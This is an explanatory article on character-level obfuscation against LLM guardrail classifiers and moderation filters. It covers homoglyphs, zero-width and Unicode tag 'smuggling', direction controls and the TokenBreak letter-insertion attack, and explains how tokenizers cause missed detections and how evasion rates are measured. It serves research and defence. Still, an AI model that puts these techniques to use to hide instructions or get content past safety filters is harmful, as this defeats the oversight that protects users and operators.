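# Character-level obfuscation against guardrail classifiers and content moderation filters

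## What the filters are and how their errors are measured

Character-level obfuscation means changing, adding or hiding characters so that software processes a text differently while a person, or a capable enough program, can still recover the meaning. In the simplest case, a digit replaces one letter of a banned word, so the word no longer matches a list of banned words but any human reader can still understand it. The technique now also targets chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs). Many chatbots have a filter, a separate system that labels text as acceptable or not before it reaches the model or a reader. The protected model is the LLM whose inputs or outputs the filter checks. Problems arise when the protected model can interpret an altered text but the filter can't.

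### The path of a message

Software represents text as a sequence of numbers. Unicode, the standard for representing the world's writing systems, gives each character a number called its code point. Capital A, for example, is 65. A program that compares two texts compares these numbers, regardless of how the characters look on the screen. Before a language model can process the text, a component called the tokenizer splits it into units called tokens. A common word is often a single token, but an odd spelling of it usually becomes several. The filter and the model it protects may well use different tokenizers.

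The customer's message goes first to the input filter, which returns a label or a score. The application compares the score with a threshold and either blocks the message or lets it through. If the message passes, the protected model usually receives the original characters and writes a reply. An output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) shows this basic design, with a filter on each side of the model. The input filter and the model therefore process the same string, but the design doesn't guarantee that they interpret it the same way.

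Products differ in how they follow this plan. Microsoft's cloud platform for AI, Foundry, offers checks at four points: the user's input, the final output, what an agent proposes to send to a tool, and what the tool sends back. Agents are models that carry out tasks with the help of other software. Both tool checks were still in preview in June 2026. When a check finds something, the platform attaches a note to the text and may also block it. For categories such as violence, the customer chooses how severe the content must be to trigger this response.

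OpenAI's arrangement is looser because it doesn't block text automatically. A developer who uses an OpenAI model such as GPT-6.2 Astra to generate text can request moderation scores for the input and output in the same call. The model generates its answer regardless of the scores, and OpenAI tells developers to treat them as signals for their own policy. If the reply is streamed, the scores arrive only once it is complete, so an application that displays the stream live shows the text before receiving the scores.

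### Harmful content and prompt attacks

Some filters screen for harmful content, such as threats or hate speech. Others screen for attempts to manipulate the model they protect, known as prompt injections and jailbreaks. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions its developer did not intend, often planted in a document or web page that the model processes. A jailbreak is a prompt that aims to override the model's safety training.

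Hackett and colleagues concede that the boundary between jailbreaks and prompt injection is ambiguous, and vendors define it differently. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation treats them as separate categories. Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025) classifies jailbreaks as "direct" prompt injection and reserves "indirect" for instructions inside emails and other outside material. The same prompt can therefore be labeled differently in different evaluations.

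The distinction between an attack and harmful content affects what counts as an error. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, that filter should label a prompt malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful. By this standard, the filter makes no error when it lets through a plain request for something dangerous.

### Kinds of filter

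The oldest kind of filter is the keyword rule, a list of words or patterns that a program searches for. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a shift from such lists to classifiers built on language models, but lists are still used. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* documents a gateway product that connects applications to Microsoft's service and offers custom blocklists alongside the machine-learned categories. A keyword rule matches code points, so changing one character in a listed word defeats it unless the system first normalizes the text, that is, rewrites it into a standard form.

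Small classifiers are the next kind of filter. Developers take a compact pretrained model from the BERT family, which turns text into numbers and doesn't generate text, and fine-tune it (train it further) on labelled examples. A filter of this kind that targets prompt injections and jailbreaks is called a prompt-attack detector. Meta introduced a well-known one, Prompt Guard, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It is a fine-tuned version of mDeBERTa-v3-base with 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The security company Protect AI built two detectors on the related DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 184 million. Part of the difference in size arises because Meta's figure covers only the "backbone" and leaves out the large table that turns tokens into vectors. NVIDIA's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect uses a different design, feeding numerical summaries of the text into a random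 forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. *Overflip* (2026) tested nine lightweight filters with between 22 million and 596 million parameters.

Meta has since replaced Prompt Guard with version 2, which comes in 86-million and 22-million-parameter sizes, and tells developers to migrate. The new version labels text as either benign or malicious, whereas the first had separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. It also has a modified tokenizer, which Meta says resists inserted whitespace and fragmented tokens. Both sizes accept at most 512 tokens, so an application has to split longer messages and check each piece. Hackett and colleagues tested the first version, so their results may not apply to version 2.

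A guard model is a language model fine-tuned or prompted to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, usually according to a written policy supplied with the text. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) compared fifteen set-ups with 1.5 to 9.2 billion parameters. Thirteen were dedicated guard models, six of them from Meta's Llama Guard line or built on it, and the other two used a general-purpose Mistral model with a moderation prompt. A current example is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), which has 4 billion parameters and is based on Google's Gemma 3. It takes a prompt, with an optional image, response and customer policy, and labels the prompt and any response. Guard models now span a wider range of sizes, and Harsh and colleagues included one with half a billion parameters and another, OpenAI's GPT-OSS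 Safeguard, with 20 billion.

Commercial services offer filters like these through a web interface. Microsoft's appears most often in the evasion literature, under the name Azure AI Content Safety, and includes a component for prompt attacks called Prompt Shields. Microsoft now also calls the service Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane, in a notice added to its 2025 announcement, and *Foundry Safety*, in the title of a product page, but the platform's documentation still credits the classifiers to Azure AI Content Safety. Prompt Shields returns only a label, so outside testers can't see how close a text came to the threshold. OpenAI's current service, omni-moderation-latest, runs on a model derived from GPT-4o and launched in 2024, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and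 warns that policies tied to particular scores may need recalibration. Published measurements of any hosted filter likewise describe the service only as it was on the day of the test.

### Why the filter is usually the smaller model

The filter has to run on every message, often twice, while the user waits. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) measured filters' speed and memory use on one type of graphics processor. A small DeBERTa classifier took about 0.02 seconds per text and used 0.4 gigabytes of memory, while Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, took 0.14 seconds and used 16 gigabytes. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) reports that cloud safety services and general-purpose language models used as judges often add 250 to 900 milliseconds to a request, and puts the limit for real-time applications at about 100 milliseconds. Small filters are also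 very cheap. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* page lists a price of three cents per million tokens.

The evidence is mixed on how much accuracy a developer loses by choosing a smaller guard model. Across 14 open guard models, Harsh and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between size and the share of unsafe text caught (r = 0.21). But those models also differ in training data and thresholds, either of which could hide an effect of size. Within a single family, *TRACE* (2026) found that larger versions detect consistently better, whereas *UniGuard* (2026) found only marginal gains from scaling its own design from 0.6 billion to 4 or 8 billion parameters. Size probably helps somewhat, and training matters more. OpenAI recommends its large reasoning guard model over a small classifier for nuanced or fast-changing kinds of harm, when label quality matters more than delay.

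Training the filter separately lets a company update it without changing the protected model, or use the same filter with several vendors' models. A prompt that gets the protected model to break its rules also won't necessarily work on a classifier that can only output a label. This protection is weaker for guard models, which are themselves language models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports cases in which two guard models answered harmful prompts instead of labelling them.

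Keeping a filter separate from the model it protects also has a drawback, which character-level obfuscation exploits. Hackett and colleagues point out that the filter's training data can differ entirely from the model's, so the filter may fail on altered spellings that the model handles.

### Misses and false alarms

A filter can go wrong in two directions, and each has its own rate:

- The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that the filter labels acceptable. Papers also call it the false negative rate, and many report its complement, recall: a recall of 84% is a miss rate of 16%.
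- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless texts that the filter labels harmful.

Miss rates and false-alarm rates need to be read together, because a filter can avoid every miss by blocking everything or every false alarm by passing everything. For filters that produce a score, the balance between the two errors depends on the threshold. Harsh and colleagues found a similar effect with Alibaba's Qwen Guard, which has a middle label, "controversial". Counting that label as unsafe, without changing the model or the texts, cut the miss rate from 53% to 16% but caused more false alarms.

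Because most traffic is harmless, even a low false alarm rate can block many harmless messages. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day blocks 10,000 of them. Meta therefore reports how much Prompt Guard catches when the threshold allows 1% false alarms. On the company's private English test, the first version caught 21.2% of jailbreaks at that setting, and version 2 caught 97.5%. The AUC, a more common measure that averages over all thresholds and reaches 1 for a perfect filter, rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, so the first version already looked nearly perfect by that measure.

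A miss rate also depends heavily on the test texts. Bassani and Sanchez measured a miss rate of 1% for Llama Guard 3 8B on 100 bluntly unsafe prompts. Young, whose harmful prompts came mostly from collections of jailbreaks, found that the Llama Guard versions tested, including that one, missed between 78.2% and 95.5%. Part of the gap is probably due to jailbreak texts that contain no harmful request and so give a content filter little to detect.

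### What an evasion rate leaves out

Studies of obfuscation usually report an evasion rate, often called the attack success rate, which is the share of altered harmful texts that the filter lets through. They differ on which texts to count. Hackett and colleagues define it as the share of altered texts that pass as benign, and their definition doesn't exclude texts that the filter had missed before they were altered. *Overflip*, which lengthens prompts without changing their existing characters, started with 100 malicious prompts and kept only the 92 that Prompt Guard 2 had flagged in their original form.

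In a hypothetical test, a filter misses 40 of 100 harmful texts. After a tester alters the characters in all 100, the filter misses 70, including the original 40.

| What the tester counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All altered texts that pass | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Rise in the miss rate | 70% − 40% | 30 points |
| Texts caught before and missed after | 30 of 60 | 50% |

All three results are correct, but "70% evasion" includes 40 texts that the filter missed even when they were unaltered. Comparing evasion rates can also rank filters the wrong way round. A second filter that misses 2 texts unaltered and 60 altered has the lower evasion rate, yet obfuscation raised its miss rate by 58 percentage points, nearly twice the increase for the first filter. A 40% miss rate on unaltered text is realistic. In the baseline test by Hackett and colleagues, Azure Prompt Shield caught only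 58.92% of unaltered prompt injections.

The table assumes that altering a text never helps a filter catch it, which can be false. Some filters treat odd-looking text as suspicious, so an alteration may cause them to flag a text they had missed before. A net rise of 30 misses could then consist of 35 new misses and 5 new catches, which only a text-by-text comparison would reveal. Because these filters may also flag harmless texts once they are altered, a careful test includes those too. Bassani and Sanchez applied the same changes to 100 safe prompts, which distinguishes a filter that classifies altered text correctly from one that flags anything misspelled.

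An evasion rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. No single kind of typo in Bassani and Sanchez's test got more than 13% of the unsafe prompts past Llama Guard 3 8B. When they picked the most effective kind for each prompt, the figure rose to 20%. A text that passes the filter doesn't help the attacker if the protected model can't understand it. *Overflip* therefore sent the prompts that passed the filter to two language models and recorded whether each complied, refused or misunderstood.

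## How characters can be swapped, added or hidden

The word "scope" reaches a filter as five code points, one for each letter. To obfuscate it, a writer can replace some of these code points, add new ones, change their order or leave some out. In each case, a reader still sees the word or something close to it. In hidden encoding, the writer instead spells the word in characters that display nothing, so a reader may see only an emoji.

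The techniques also differ in whether software can restore the original text exactly, which limits how well a system can undo them before classification.

| Technique | What a person sees | What software receives | Exact restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters (homoglyphs) | scope | Five code points, some or all from another alphabet | Not always: some look-alikes are ambiguous |
| Digits for letters (leetspeak) | sc0pe | Letters and digits | No: requires a guess from context |
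| Accents | scöpé | Accented letters, or letters plus separate marks | Only if the original had no accents |
| Full-width letters | ｓｃｏｐｅ | Five code points from a separate set of letters | Yes, unless the original used them too |
| Spaces, punctuation or emoji | s c o p e | The five letters with other characters between them | Only if software can tell which characters the writer added |
| Zero-width characters | scope | The five letters plus invisible code points | Yes in English, not in every language |
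| Direction controls | scope | Letters in a different order, plus invisible controls | Yes, by working out the display order |
| Backspace characters | scope | Extra letters, each followed by a backspace | Yes, by carrying out the deletions |
| Dropped or swapped letters | scpe | Ordinary letters, with one missing or out of place | No |
| Hidden encoding | An emoji, or nothing | A series of invisible code points | Yes, if the software knows the encoding |

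### Substitution

Unicode 18.0 contains 172,848 characters (Unicode Consortium, 2026), and many of them look alike because many alphabets share letter shapes. The Latin letter c and the Cyrillic letter es look the same in most fonts, but they have different code points, 99 and 1089, because they are different letters. Es stands for an "s" sound and has its own place in the Russian alphabet.

All five letters of "scope" have Cyrillic look-alikes, and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) uses the word as an example. This standard helps software detect deceptive names, such as a web address that imitates a bank's. One of its checks detects mixed alphabets, so it would catch "scope" with a single Cyrillic letter. The all-Cyrillic version passes that check because it uses only one alphabet. Look-alikes can also change the length of a word. The Croatian word *ljeto* ("summer")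 normally has five code points, but it has four if "lj" is replaced with the single Unicode character that looks like it.

To test whether two strings look alike, the standard's method replaces every character in each string with a representative of its look-alike group. If the resulting "skeletons" match, a person could confuse the strings. A program can't recover the original text from a skeleton because several characters share one representative. For example, the digit 1 becomes a lowercase L, which would corrupt any number containing a 1. The Unicode Consortium warns that skeletons aren't intended for display and compares them to hash codes, which programs use only to compare or look up data.

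Leetspeak is easier for a person to notice but harder for a program to reverse. Its digits also appear in a great deal of harmless text, so software can't treat them as suspicious in themselves. It has to determine from context which digits stand for letters, and which letters they stand for. In an example from Hackett and colleagues, "Hello" becomes a capital H followed by what could be a four-digit number.

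Unicode allows most accented letters to be written either as a single code point or as a plain letter followed by a combining mark, a character that attaches to the one before it. Combining marks can also underline every letter of a word, another technique that Hackett and colleagues tested. Software can separate the marks from the letters and delete them, which correctly turns "scöpé" into "scope". But accents, or diacritics, are a normal part of many languages, and deleting them can change a word's meaning, as when the German *schön* ("beautiful") becomes *schon* ("already").

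Full-width letters are as wide as a Chinese or Japanese character. Unicode includes them so that text from older East Asian computer systems can be converted without losing the distinction between wide and narrow letters. The standard records which ordinary letter corresponds to each full-width one, so replacing them with ordinary letters is simple. The replacement loses information only if the author used the wide letters on purpose.

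### Insertion

Putting a space between adjacent letters turns "scope" into "s c o p e", which has nine code points but is still readable to people. Deleting the spaces restores the word, but deleting every space in a full sentence also runs the words together, so software has to work out which spaces to keep. Deleting punctuation causes a similar problem. For example, removing every hyphen would turn "re-sign" into "resign". An emoji in the middle of a word is easy to spot, but one elsewhere in a message may carry part of the meaning.

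Zero-width characters leave no visible gap. If a writer puts one in the middle of "scope", software receives six code points while the reader sees the usual word. These characters have legitimate uses:

- The zero-width space marks where a line may break in languages that don't put visible spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer.
- The zero-width non-joiner keeps neighbouring letters from connecting. The Unicode Consortium's security standard gives a Persian word that means "names of" without this character and "a letter" with it.
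- The zero-width joiner requests a closer connection. The Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs one to look right, and joiners also combine several emoji into a single picture.

In English text, deleting these characters almost always restores the original. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, advises that spell-checkers and search functions should normally ignore joiners and non-joiners when matching words, except in scripts where they affect spelling, most notably those of India. An English-language filter that fails on a word containing a joiner is therefore not following long-standing advice. Designing a filter for many languages is harder, because deleting joiners can expose disguised words but can also change the spelling of ordinary ones.

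### Reordering and deletion

Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, and a document may mix them with English. Software usually stores mixed text in reading order, then applies Unicode's bidirectional algorithm to arrange it on the screen. For cases that the algorithm can't settle alone, Unicode provides twelve invisible direction controls. Some override the normal direction of the letters, so a writer can store "scope" as "epocs" and still have it display as "scope".

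Deleting these controls doesn't restore the word, because the remaining letters are still in the wrong order. To recover it, software has to apply the bidirectional algorithm and record the letters in the order they would appear on screen. A keyword rule that skips invisible characters will therefore find a word containing a zero-width space but miss one that is stored backwards and displayed correctly by a direction control.

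The "bidirectional text" that Hackett and colleagues tested differs, at least in their printed example, because "Hello" appears backwards to the reader as well. They also tested upside-down text, which replaces letters with characters that look like them when rotated, such as ə, a letter of the Azerbaijani alphabet, and reverses their order.

The simplest changes need no special characters. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), a study of tools that detect machine-written text, lists the four classic typing errors as insertion, deletion, substitution and transposition (swapping two letters). Deleting a letter loses information, since "scpe" could have been "scope" or "scape" and a reader can only tell which from the context. People often make the same errors by accident, so a typo alone is not a sign of obfuscation.

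Researchers use the word "deletion" for two different operations. Hackett and colleagues use it for leaving letters out. Others use it for adding unwanted letters, each followed by a backspace character. Software that carries out the backspaces displays only the intended text, but a filter that ignores them also receives the extra letters. Backspace is one of 65 control codes that Unicode keeps for compatibility with older standards. The Unicode Consortium generally leaves the effect of these codes to each application, so the trick works only where the display software deletes the letters.

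### *Bad Characters* and its four classes

Spammers and phishers used some of these tricks before researchers tested them systematically on language software. *Stumbling Blocks* traces homoglyphs in the security literature to a 2002 paper. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) later found that replacing characters with visually similar ones substantially lowered the performance of the leading language models of the time but had little or no effect on human readers.

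*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) organized the field. It considered only changes that a reader can't see and sorted them into four classes: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings, and deletions that use backspaces. Leetspeak, accents, added spaces and ordinary typos are excluded because readers can see them. The boundary depends partly on the font, which determines how a character looks and whether it appears at all. The study used a single font with broad Unicode coverage to decide what counted as invisible.

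The experiments tested eight models, five open and three commercial, on five tasks, including translation and toxic comment detection. For each sentence, a program searched for the most damaging set of up to five changes, using only the model's outputs.

Two of the eight were content filters. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions lowered the performance of IBM's Toxic Content Classifier by up to 75% on 250 toxic sentences from Wikipedia discussions. They also worked against Google's Perspective API, a widely used moderation service, in a test with 50 sentences. Invisible characters had no effect on either filter. Boucher and colleagues thought this was most likely because the tokenizer ignored them, so even in 2021 the success of invisible characters depended on how the filter prepared its text.

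The other tasks produced similar results. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers could make a model give an answer of their choice in as many as 80.0% of cases with up to five changes. When the model returned only its answer, without probabilities, the figure was 79.6%. Withholding the score, as the commercial filter Prompt Shields does, may therefore offer little protection against someone who can keep trying.

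These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2021 or earlier and none was a prompt-attack detector or a guard model. The results also reflect a determined attacker, since the program tried many versions of each sentence and kept the most effective one. Comparisons between the classes need care because one "change" meant a single character for homoglyphs and invisible characters, but two for a deletion and ten for a reordering. Reorderings may look stronger partly because they add more characters.

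In a further experiment, the researchers tried to recover the text as a reader sees it by turning altered sentences into images and running text-recognition software on them. They then gave the result to a translation model. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the quality of translations of unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread them.

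Later studies applied the same classification to other kinds of text. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) used all four classes on computer code that GPT models had to interpret. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters for text messages, tested whether altered messages survive delivery. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact over both SMS and its successor RCS, and looked identical on Android phones and iPhones. The study limited its invisible changes to those two classes, which are probably the most practical of the four. Boucher and colleagues had noted that deletions are harder to use because copying and pasting usually loses the deleted text.

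### Text hidden in invisible characters

All four of these classes leave the word visible on the screen. Hidden encoding conceals it by using invisible characters as a code for letters. Hackett and colleagues encode "Hello" so that it appears as a single emoji, which they call emoji smuggling, or doesn't appear at all, which they call Unicode tag smuggling. Both techniques are named after the characters that carry the text.

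Tag characters are 97 code points, most of them invisible counterparts of ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Their original purpose was to label the language of a passage within plain text. The scheme turned out to be complicated and unnecessary, and the Unicode Consortium deprecated it, advising against further use. It later reused the characters in flag emoji. The flag of Scotland, for example, consists of a black flag emoji followed by invisible tag characters that spell the region's code. According to Emojipedia's *Emoji Tag Sequence*, regional flags are the only current use.

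Only one of the 97 tag characters is now deprecated, the one that used to introduce a language label, but some security papers still describe the whole set that way, including *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026). Some flag emoji use tag characters, so a system that deletes them all will damage those flags, although it won't harm ordinary writing. The Unicode Consortium points out that software can easily identify tag characters because they never stand for visible text.

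A variation selector follows a character and chooses between versions of its appearance. Some selectors choose between the plain and colourful forms of an emoji, and others between variants of Mongolian letters or Chinese characters. A selector should change a character's appearance only if the combination is on the Unicode Consortium's official lists, so a long series of selectors after an emoji normally looks like the emoji alone. Such a series is hard to explain except as hidden text, but a single selector is no sign of it because many everyday emoji include one.

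A long enough series of zero-width characters can also encode a hidden message, and a hundred in a row may be enough for a sentence. Graves tested this method alongside tag characters. The type of character therefore doesn't always reveal the technique, since a single zero-width space inside "scope" just alters a visible word. Software that knows the encoding can recover the hidden text exactly. Graves found that language models vary in their ability to do so, and that it depends heavily on whether the model can run code.

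Better training might teach a filter to recognize an altered spelling of "scope", because the filter still receives something related to the word. With hidden encoding, it may receive no familiar letters at all. If the filter's software discards invisible characters before classification, only the emoji is left, and "harmless" is the correct label for an emoji. A study would still count the result as a miss, because the protected model receives the original string, including the hidden message. The visible part can also be ordinary text. Graves placed hidden instructions inside simple trivia questions, so a person checking the input would have seen only a question.

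Hackett and colleagues tested twelve techniques, ten that alter visible text and two that hide it. An average evasion rate over all twelve combines cases where a filter failed to recognize altered words with cases where it may have had no words to recognize. A filter could handle misspellings well and still miss every hidden message.

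## How the tokenizer turns a small edit into a missed detection

A classifier works on tokens, and one wrong letter can change every token in a word. Each token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs". A tokenizer that splits the word into "dog" and "s" lets the model reuse what it has learned about "dog". If "dogs" is a single token, it has its own ID and vector, and the model has to learn from examples that it is related to "dog".

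Earlier language software often treated each word as one unit. *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (2017) explains that most misspelled words were missing from such a system's vocabulary, so the system replaced them all with the same "unknown" marker. Modern tokenizers usually break an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces instead. This keeps the letters, but the pieces may have little to do with the word. In one of the paper's examples, "used" is a single unit, while the typo "uesd" becomes "u", "es" and "d".

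### Three ways to cut a word

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), WordPiece or Unigram. All three build a vocabulary from a large sample of text before model training begins, and they tend to give words that are common in that sample a token of their own. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer built from web text may well have a single token for the typo "teh".

BPE grew out of a compression technique, and *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) counts it among the dominant choices for large language models. BPE starts with single characters or bytes and merges the most frequent adjacent pair in the sample into a new token. It repeats this step until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

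To cut a new word, a BPE tokenizer splits it into the smallest units and then applies the merges it has learned, giving priority to those it learned first. Each merge has a rank, and a lower rank means an earlier merge. Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, traces the process for "hello", using the vocabulary of Alibaba's language model Qwen 2:

| Current pieces | Ranks of the possible merges | Merge applied |
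|---|---|---|
| h, e, l, l, o | he 383, el 301, ll 654, lo 385 | el |
| h, el, l, o | hel 49122, ell 613, lo 385 | lo |
| h, el, lo | hel 49122, ello 4791 | ello |
| h, ello | hello 14990 | hello |

WordPiece, the method behind BERT, also builds its vocabulary by merging. According to *Comparative Analysis of Tokenization Algorithms for Low-Resource Language Dzongkha* (2025), it picks the pair that most increases the likelihood of the sample, which is the probability that a simple statistical model assigns to the text, rather than the most frequent pair. It also splits new words differently, taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, then the longest that matches the beginning of the remainder, and so on to the end. It doesn't go back to check whether a shorter first piece would have given a better split.

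Unigram builds its vocabulary in the opposite direction. It starts with a very large set of pieces and repeatedly removes those whose loss does the least damage to the likelihood. Every remaining piece has a probability, and the tokenizer chooses the split whose pieces have the highest combined probability. For a split into pieces x₁ to xₙ, the score is:

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)

Probabilities are below 1, so their logarithms are negative and the best score is closest to zero. In Prompt Guard 2's vocabulary, for example, Chester found a score of about −9.81 for the piece "their", a probability of roughly one in 18,000. A standard search method, the Viterbi algorithm, finds the split with the best total without computing every possible split.

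SentencePiece is a software library that can run either BPE or Unigram, so readers can't tell from the name alone how a tokenizer splits words. Research papers sometimes list it alongside BPE and Unigram as a separate method.

### One added letter

Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer compared the three methods on a harmless word with an extra letter at the front. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, report these splits:

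| Method | "instructions" | "finstructions" |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | One token | fin, struct, ions |
| WordPiece | One token | fins, truct, ions |
| Unigram | One token | "instruction" survives as one token |

With WordPiece, matching starts at the extra letter. The longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of "finstructions" is "fins", which includes the first three letters of the original word. The tokenizer then has to split the remaining "tructions", so it can't produce the token "instruction".

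BPE breaks up "instructions" because the "i" and "n" merge with the new "f" to form "fin". They can then no longer become part of "instructions", and the vocabulary contains no merge that joins the three final pieces. Evans and colleagues simplify when they describe BPE as working from the beginning of the word, since the first merge in the "hello" example happens in the middle. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) treats left-to-right cutting as an alternative to the usual procedure, which applies merges in the order they were learned.

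Unigram compares complete splits, so an added first letter doesn't force a particular split. Suppose, with invented log probabilities, that the pieces of "finstructions" score −8 for "f", −10 for "instruction" and −6 for "s", a total of −24, while "fin", "struct" and "ions" score −12 each, a total of −36. The tokenizer chooses the split containing "instruction" because the difference of 12 makes it about 160,000 times as probable. Unigram keeps a familiar word only when the split containing it has the best total, which isn't guaranteed for every word or added letter.

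### Why the fragments mislead a classifier

Fine-tuning teaches a classifier which tokens and combinations of tokens tend to occur with each label. If "instructions" occurs more often in prompt injections than in harmless messages, its presence will push the score towards "malicious". The fragments of the misspelled word have learned representations too, but these reflect other uses, such as "fins" in text about fish and "struct" as a keyword in C. The classifier might still recognize the word from the combination of fragments, but only if its training has prepared it to.

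Some detectors rely heavily on a few tokens. Chester used a tool that estimates how much each token contributes to the label, and found that "previous" and "instruction" strongly influenced Prompt Guard 2's malicious verdict. Evans and colleagues found that an altered prompt that got past one classifier sometimes got past others. They attribute this to the classifiers relying on the same tokens, which is plausible for filters trained to detect the same kind of attack.

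*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured how much random errors disturb the token sequence. Across five tokenizer families, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting an entire word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. Damaging a given share of a text's characters disturbed the tokens four to ten times as much as damaging the same share of its words, partly because a text contains several times as many characters as words.

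The disturbance also lowered performance on a test of sentence similarity. Nine embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors so that software can compare their meanings, retained 87 to 89% of their clean-text performance with one word in ten missing, but 51 to 63% with one character in ten replaced.

Models responded almost identically to missing words, but their responses to altered characters varied much more. To check whether tokenization was responsible, Tao and colleagues kept the share of damaged characters constant but grouped the damage into longer blocks, which leaves more words intact. As the blocks grew from one character to twelve, the disturbance to the tokens halved, and the variation between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. This variation matters for filters because a filter and the model it protects may use different tokenizers.

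A model that reads individual characters should be less affected, since a changed letter can't alter how the rest of the word is divided. Tao and colleagues trained the character-level model CANINE and three subword models on sentence similarity in the same way. When one character in ten was replaced, CANINE retained 70% of its performance and the others retained 49 to 55%, although all four handled missing words about equally well. CANINE differs from the other models in more than its tokenizer, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the tokenizer's effect.

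The number of changed tokens explains only part of the effect. When a missing word and a character error disturbed the tokens equally, the missing word shifted the model's representation about three times as far, presumably because it also removed meaning. These experiments explain the mechanism but don't measure a filter's miss rate, because they tested embedding models and general language models, and they used random errors, whereas an attacker can choose which letter to change.

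Heavier obfuscation is easier to see in the tokens. *Broken-Token* (2025) reports that BPE splits obfuscated prompts into many more, shorter tokens than ordinary text. In the HiddenLayer example, the average length falls from 12 characters per token to just over 4. But a single altered word would barely change the average for a long message.

### What TokenBreak found

TokenBreak, named by Evans and colleagues, adds letters to a text so that a classifier changes its label while a person or a language model can still follow the text. They tested nine classifiers that detect prompt injections, toxic language or spam, using 1,000 samples for each classifier.

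| Tokenizer | Model families | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | BERT, DistilBERT | 11.90 to 78.93% |
| BPE | RoBERTa | 2.09 to 25.26% |
| Unigram | DeBERTa-v2, DeBERTa-v3 | 0% |

A program searched for a successful alteration of each text, so the rates apply to an attacker who can query the filter repeatedly. A single random typo would succeed less often.

Evans and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer determines whether a classifier is vulnerable, and they recommend models that use Unigram. The zero in the last row agrees with how the three methods split "finstructions". But success rates vary widely within each method. The attack worked more than six times as often on the most vulnerable WordPiece classifier as on the least vulnerable one, which resisted it better than the worst BPE classifier did. The tokenization method can't explain differences between classifiers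 that share it. Those differences may come from the task, the fine-tuning data or the threshold.

The experiment also doesn't rule out other explanations for the zero. *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (2020) points out that developers can't change a pretrained model's vocabulary when they adapt it to a new task. Choosing a tokenizer therefore means choosing a model family, and the only Unigram families Evans and colleagues list are two versions of DeBERTa. DeBERTa also differs from BERT in its attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. DeBERTa-v3 learned partly by detecting tokens that a second model had substituted into a text, which might itself help a classifier handle odd fragments. The classifiers came ready-made from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so their fine-tuning data may also have differed.

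A better test would change only the tokenizer. TokenBreak's proposed defence comes close because it adds a Unigram step in front of an existing classifier. For a controlled comparison, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, sources of training text and starting values but different tokenizers. They then tested the models on clean and altered versions of simple multiple-choice questions.

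On English text with typos, look-alike letters, scanning errors and irregular spacing, the model with XGLM's Unigram tokenizer lost 12% of its accuracy, while the one with multilingual BERT's WordPiece tokenizer lost 18%. The direction agrees with TokenBreak, but the gap is modest, and the ten BPE tokenizers ranged from 11 to 19%, so the best of them did slightly better than Unigram. One Unigram and one WordPiece tokenizer are too few to rank the methods reliably. The experiment also didn't include an attacker searching for the most damaging letter, which may be where Unigram has the greatest advantage.

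In the same experiment, XGLM's model lost only 11% of its accuracy when the English text used decorative Unicode letters, while the other 13 lost between 51 and 61%. It lost less because XGLM's tokenizer converts such letters to ordinary ones before cutting the text, but the result could easily be mistaken for an effect of the tokenizer's cutting method, Unigram. Altıntaş and colleagues caution that ready-made tokenizers differ in several ways at once, including vocabulary size and the text used to build them, so a difference in robustness can't be credited to a single choice.

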